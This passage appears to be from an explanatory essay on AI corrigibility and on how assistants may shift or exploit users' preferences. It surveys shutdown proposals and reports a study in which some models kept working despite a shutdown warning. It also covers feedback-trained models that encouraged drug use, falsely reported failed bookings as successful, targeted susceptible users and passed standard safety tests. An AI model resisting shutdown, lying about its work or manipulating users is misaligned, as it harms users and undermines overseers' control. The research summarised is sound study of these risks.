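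Newer proposals try to build openness to correction into the system's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate safety goals and proves they are enough to keep a system correctable in a one-round game with private information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this approach as lexicographic, meaning that no gain on the task can outweigh a higher-ranked safety goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it, whereas the off-switch result needs a system that is already trying to serve people's values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires a system's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its other preferences.

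A system with a duty to defer gives up whatever it could have gained by overruling a mistaken person. Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model, a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants does better on average than one that always obeys. Some designs give up more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even when the long one would let it do far more good.

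Thorstad also questions whether the danger justifies these drawbacks. In one study he discusses, researchers warned thirteen models that a script was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when researchers told it that this instruction overrode all others. The models are no longer current and the maths problems were unimportant, so the study is weak evidence either way about high-stakes cases. It does suggest that an explicit duty can change behaviour greatly and that its wording matters.

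The best choice depends on how much harm a mistaken refusal would do. If Ana cancels a dinner that she would have enjoyed, she loses one dinner, so a firm duty to obey her cancellations protects her against a faulty estimate and does little harm. The assistant can still use its uncertainty to decide which dinners to ask about. The case for a duty is stronger when an action is irreversible, because a confident system with a wrong estimate would otherwise go ahead without asking. The toddler in the driverless car is a harder case, since stopping on a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on.

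## Following values that change

Ana is harder to obey when her later instructions contradict her earlier ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If Ana did this, the assistant might have misread her from the start, she might have learned something new, such as a blood test result, or her values might have changed. The assistant might also have changed her values by soothing her worries about her health, because a relaxed customer is easier to please.

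### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose Ana orders salad at eight of ten lunches in spring but only two of ten in autumn, and pizza at the rest. With β = 1, these orders are about 400 times as likely if she switched from putting health first to putting taste first over the summer as if she had put the same one first throughout. They are about 37 times as likely as if she had been indifferent all along. So something probably changed, but we can't tell what from the orders. They would be just as likely if she had always put health first and had read over the summer that pizza was much healthier than she thought.

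The designer needs other kinds of evidence. If the assistant misread her, the same values should explain her orders in both periods once the human model includes what was missing. For example, she may have ordered salads in spring because she was eating with colleagues, in which case she should order them again when she next eats with them. If she learned something, her orders should change when she gets the information and change back if she finds out it was wrong, whereas a change in values should persist after that correction.

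Detecting the assistant's influence means comparing Ana's preferences with how they would have developed if it had done nothing, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. A company can estimate the difference by switching a feature off for randomly chosen users. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which giving up Facebook made people less politically polarised and increased their reported well-being. But a trial like this measures an average effect, and nobody can observe what Ana herself would have wanted without the assistant. The explanations can also overlap. If the assistant shows her a true article about pizza because it expects the article to make her easier to please, she has learned something and the assistant has also influenced her.

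Even asking the same question repeatedly may not distinguish a real change from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when they found the choice difficult.

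The people with the steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system should learn from their earlier choices. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later choices the better guide. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, and regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices alone. The study covered only days, and its participants knew the patients weren't real, so it is weak evidence about how people's values change over years.

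### Making preferences part of the changing state

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by letting the reward function change along with the state of the world. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. An action now has some probability of leading to each combination of a new world and a new person:

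P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, which can also score steps the person takes in a different state. In the main example, Bob wants a recommender system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to enjoy them. Showing him some would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see more. The present Bob scores each step at 10 without conspiracy theories and −100 with them. The converted Bob scores the same steps at −100 without them and 100 with them, so no policy is best by both sets of scores.

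Even when the state includes θ, the designer still has to choose a rule that turns the conflicting scores into one objective, because θ doesn't determine which Bob the system should serve.

### Whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, most of which resemble something that developers or researchers already do.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Similar existing methods | Main problem |
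|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | RLHF, if raters judge an answer after reading it all | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it over long conversations | Can freeze preferences |
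| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | A few research proposals | Can't help people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | None (a new proposal) | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Most recommender systems; RLHF, if a whole answer counts as one step | Ignores later harm |
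| Privileged | One version of the person, which the designer picks | Coherent extrapolated volition; correcting for biases | The designer may pick the wrong one |
| Cautious | Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | None (a new proposal) | Often allows only inaction |

The matches are loose because developers didn't design these methods for changing preferences. RLHF appears twice because its match depends on what counts as a step. In practice, its feedback comes from many people in different moods, so the real objective is probably an unplanned mixture.

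The real-time rule can lead the system to convert Bob, even though it seems reasonable to serve whoever he is at the time. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 10 × 10 = 100. Converting him loses 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800, so the system converts him. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and converting him earns 0, so the system leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a shift that can't be reversed. If the person's average score after the shift is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the shift.

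Planning only one step ahead removes that incentive but creates others. Clickbait scores well immediately but reduces users' trust in the system later, so a system that ignores later steps will serve it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The initial rule gives the system no credit for making Bob easier to please. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more of the same. The rule also doesn't reliably preserve the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate being one. The system steers him into poetry because he originally rated it highly, and keeps him there however unhappy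 he becomes.

### Two policies for Ana

Suppose Ana's assistant can follow policy A, which leaves her tastes alone, or policy B, which shifts them. The earlier Ana, who exists now, and the later Ana, whom B would produce, can each score both policies.

| Policy | Earlier Ana's score | Later Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 |

The assistant should choose B if only the later Ana's scores count, and A if only the earlier Ana's do. Averaging the two favours B by 6.5 to 6, but it assumes that a point is worth the same to both Anas and that the later one deserves a say in the decision that creates her. The cautious rule compares each policy with inaction, which here has the same scores as A, and rejects B because the earlier Ana would lose 2 points.

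Whether that is the right answer depends on facts that aren't in the scores. B might introduce Ana to vegetables that she wrongly expects to dislike, or it might persuade her to stop caring about her health. Carroll and colleagues make this point with the example of Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is exercising, she wants the nudges, even on days when she will be too tired to welcome them. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so no rule based only on the scores can support nudging Diana but protecting Bob from conspiracy theories.

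The cautious rule permits some influence. A policy that scored 6 by Ana's earlier values and 8 by her later ones would pass. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the rule would also permit encouraging Taylor to choose either career, because every possible version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst.

But under this rule, any version of the person that the system could bring about can veto a policy, however much the other versions would gain. If a policy had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of 20 possible versions, it would have only a 12% chance of satisfying them all. Inaction always satisfies the rule, and in four of five other examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, the rule leads to the default action.

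Inaction is also hard to define for a system that has to do something. A news feed must show posts in some order, and whoever picks the default order decides what counts as influence.

### Evidence that systems shift or exploit preferences

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite earlier simulations in which recommender systems had an incentive to influence users in harmful ways to maximise their feedback. They tested whether language models would learn to do something similar by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and others asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug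 use to get better ratings and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise those users and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

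The remedies worked only partly. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

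These models mostly exploited desires that users already had, or facts that users couldn't check. A third setting came closer to changing what people wanted. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. But the researchers had designed these users to have a good experience if they tried it and to rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, a set-up the researchers call unrealistic. The models are also old, and no real users took part. The study shows what training on approval can reward, but not how often that training changes real people.

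In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One example of a severe risk to value judgments was a user repeatedly handing moral questions to the assistant. Severe risks of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

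The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distorted value judgments, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. They could see only one conversation at a time, and someone whose values had shifted might not notice or complain.

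In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. Such approval probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues point out that people may also just like to defer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the risks became more common in the rated conversations, but the cause is unclear because the people who chose to send ratings may also have changed.

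### Which changes are legitimate

On one account, a change is legitimate if the person would endorse it with accurate information. Ana's change of diet after a blood test could then be legitimate, but not one that an assistant causes by lying to her about nutrition. The account is less useful when nobody is misinformed, because the earlier and later Anas could know the same facts and still disagree about policy B. Carroll and colleagues also raise a familiar difficulty with idealised preferences. They doubt that designers could ever obtain anyone's fully informed evaluations, since no real person is ever fully informed.

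A simpler test is to ask the person afterwards whether the change was good for her. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, consider a nudge legitimate if the person later judges that it left her better off. Policy B passes that test, but so does successful manipulation, since Bob is delighted once he has been converted. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew therefore proposed that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects Bob, but it also rules out changes that people resist at first and are later glad of, such as Diana's exercise.

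People also have views about how they want to change. Ana might say she wants to learn to enjoy vegetables but doesn't want anyone to talk her out of caring about her health. The scores so far don't rate such changes directly, but Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions do so. If the earlier Ana valued learning to like vegetables at 3, her score for B would rise from 4 to 7, and B would pass the cautious rule. If B worked by weakening her concern for her health, the earlier Ana would lower her score, and B would still fail. The assistant could then distinguish two versions of B that had looked identical.

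In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI systems that try to influence them, mainly because they wanted to make their own decisions or were worried about bias.

However, people's views about how they should change can also change, and a system can influence those views too. The user who told her assistant to refuse her later requests had stated such a view, and she later rejected it. Ana may also misreport these views, as she may misreport her other values.

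Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas. They describe a person's preferences as layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and propose five limits on how a system may affect them:

1. It should not cause too much conflict between the layers, for example between Ana's appetite and her wish to be healthy.
2. The person should endorse the course of events when she looks back at the end.
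3. Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
4. Her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences should not grow.
5. The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Looking back at the end has the same weakness as Paul and Sunstein's test, because a manipulated person may endorse everything that happened. The limit on factual errors would catch lies, but probably not flattery. Much therefore depends on the limit on how far and how fast preferences move, but Kanwal and Tran's formula for it doesn't control speed. It caps the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at each moment. With a cap of 0.6, a sudden shift of 0.5 is allowed, while a gradual shift of 0.1 a month breaks the limit in the seventh month. The formula also caps the sum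 of these distances over time, so a lasting change keeps adding to this total after the person has stopped changing.

The designer must also choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may already be developing in a harmful direction, and that designers need further value judgments to decide which changes are improvements. They propose a framework and report no experiments with it.

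They argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. If an assistant only orders Ana's dinner, it may be enough to ask her now and then how she would like her diet to change. A chatbot she talks to every evening about her marriage has far more power to change her. Her answers to the same kind of question would be weaker evidence, because the chatbot would have helped shape them.
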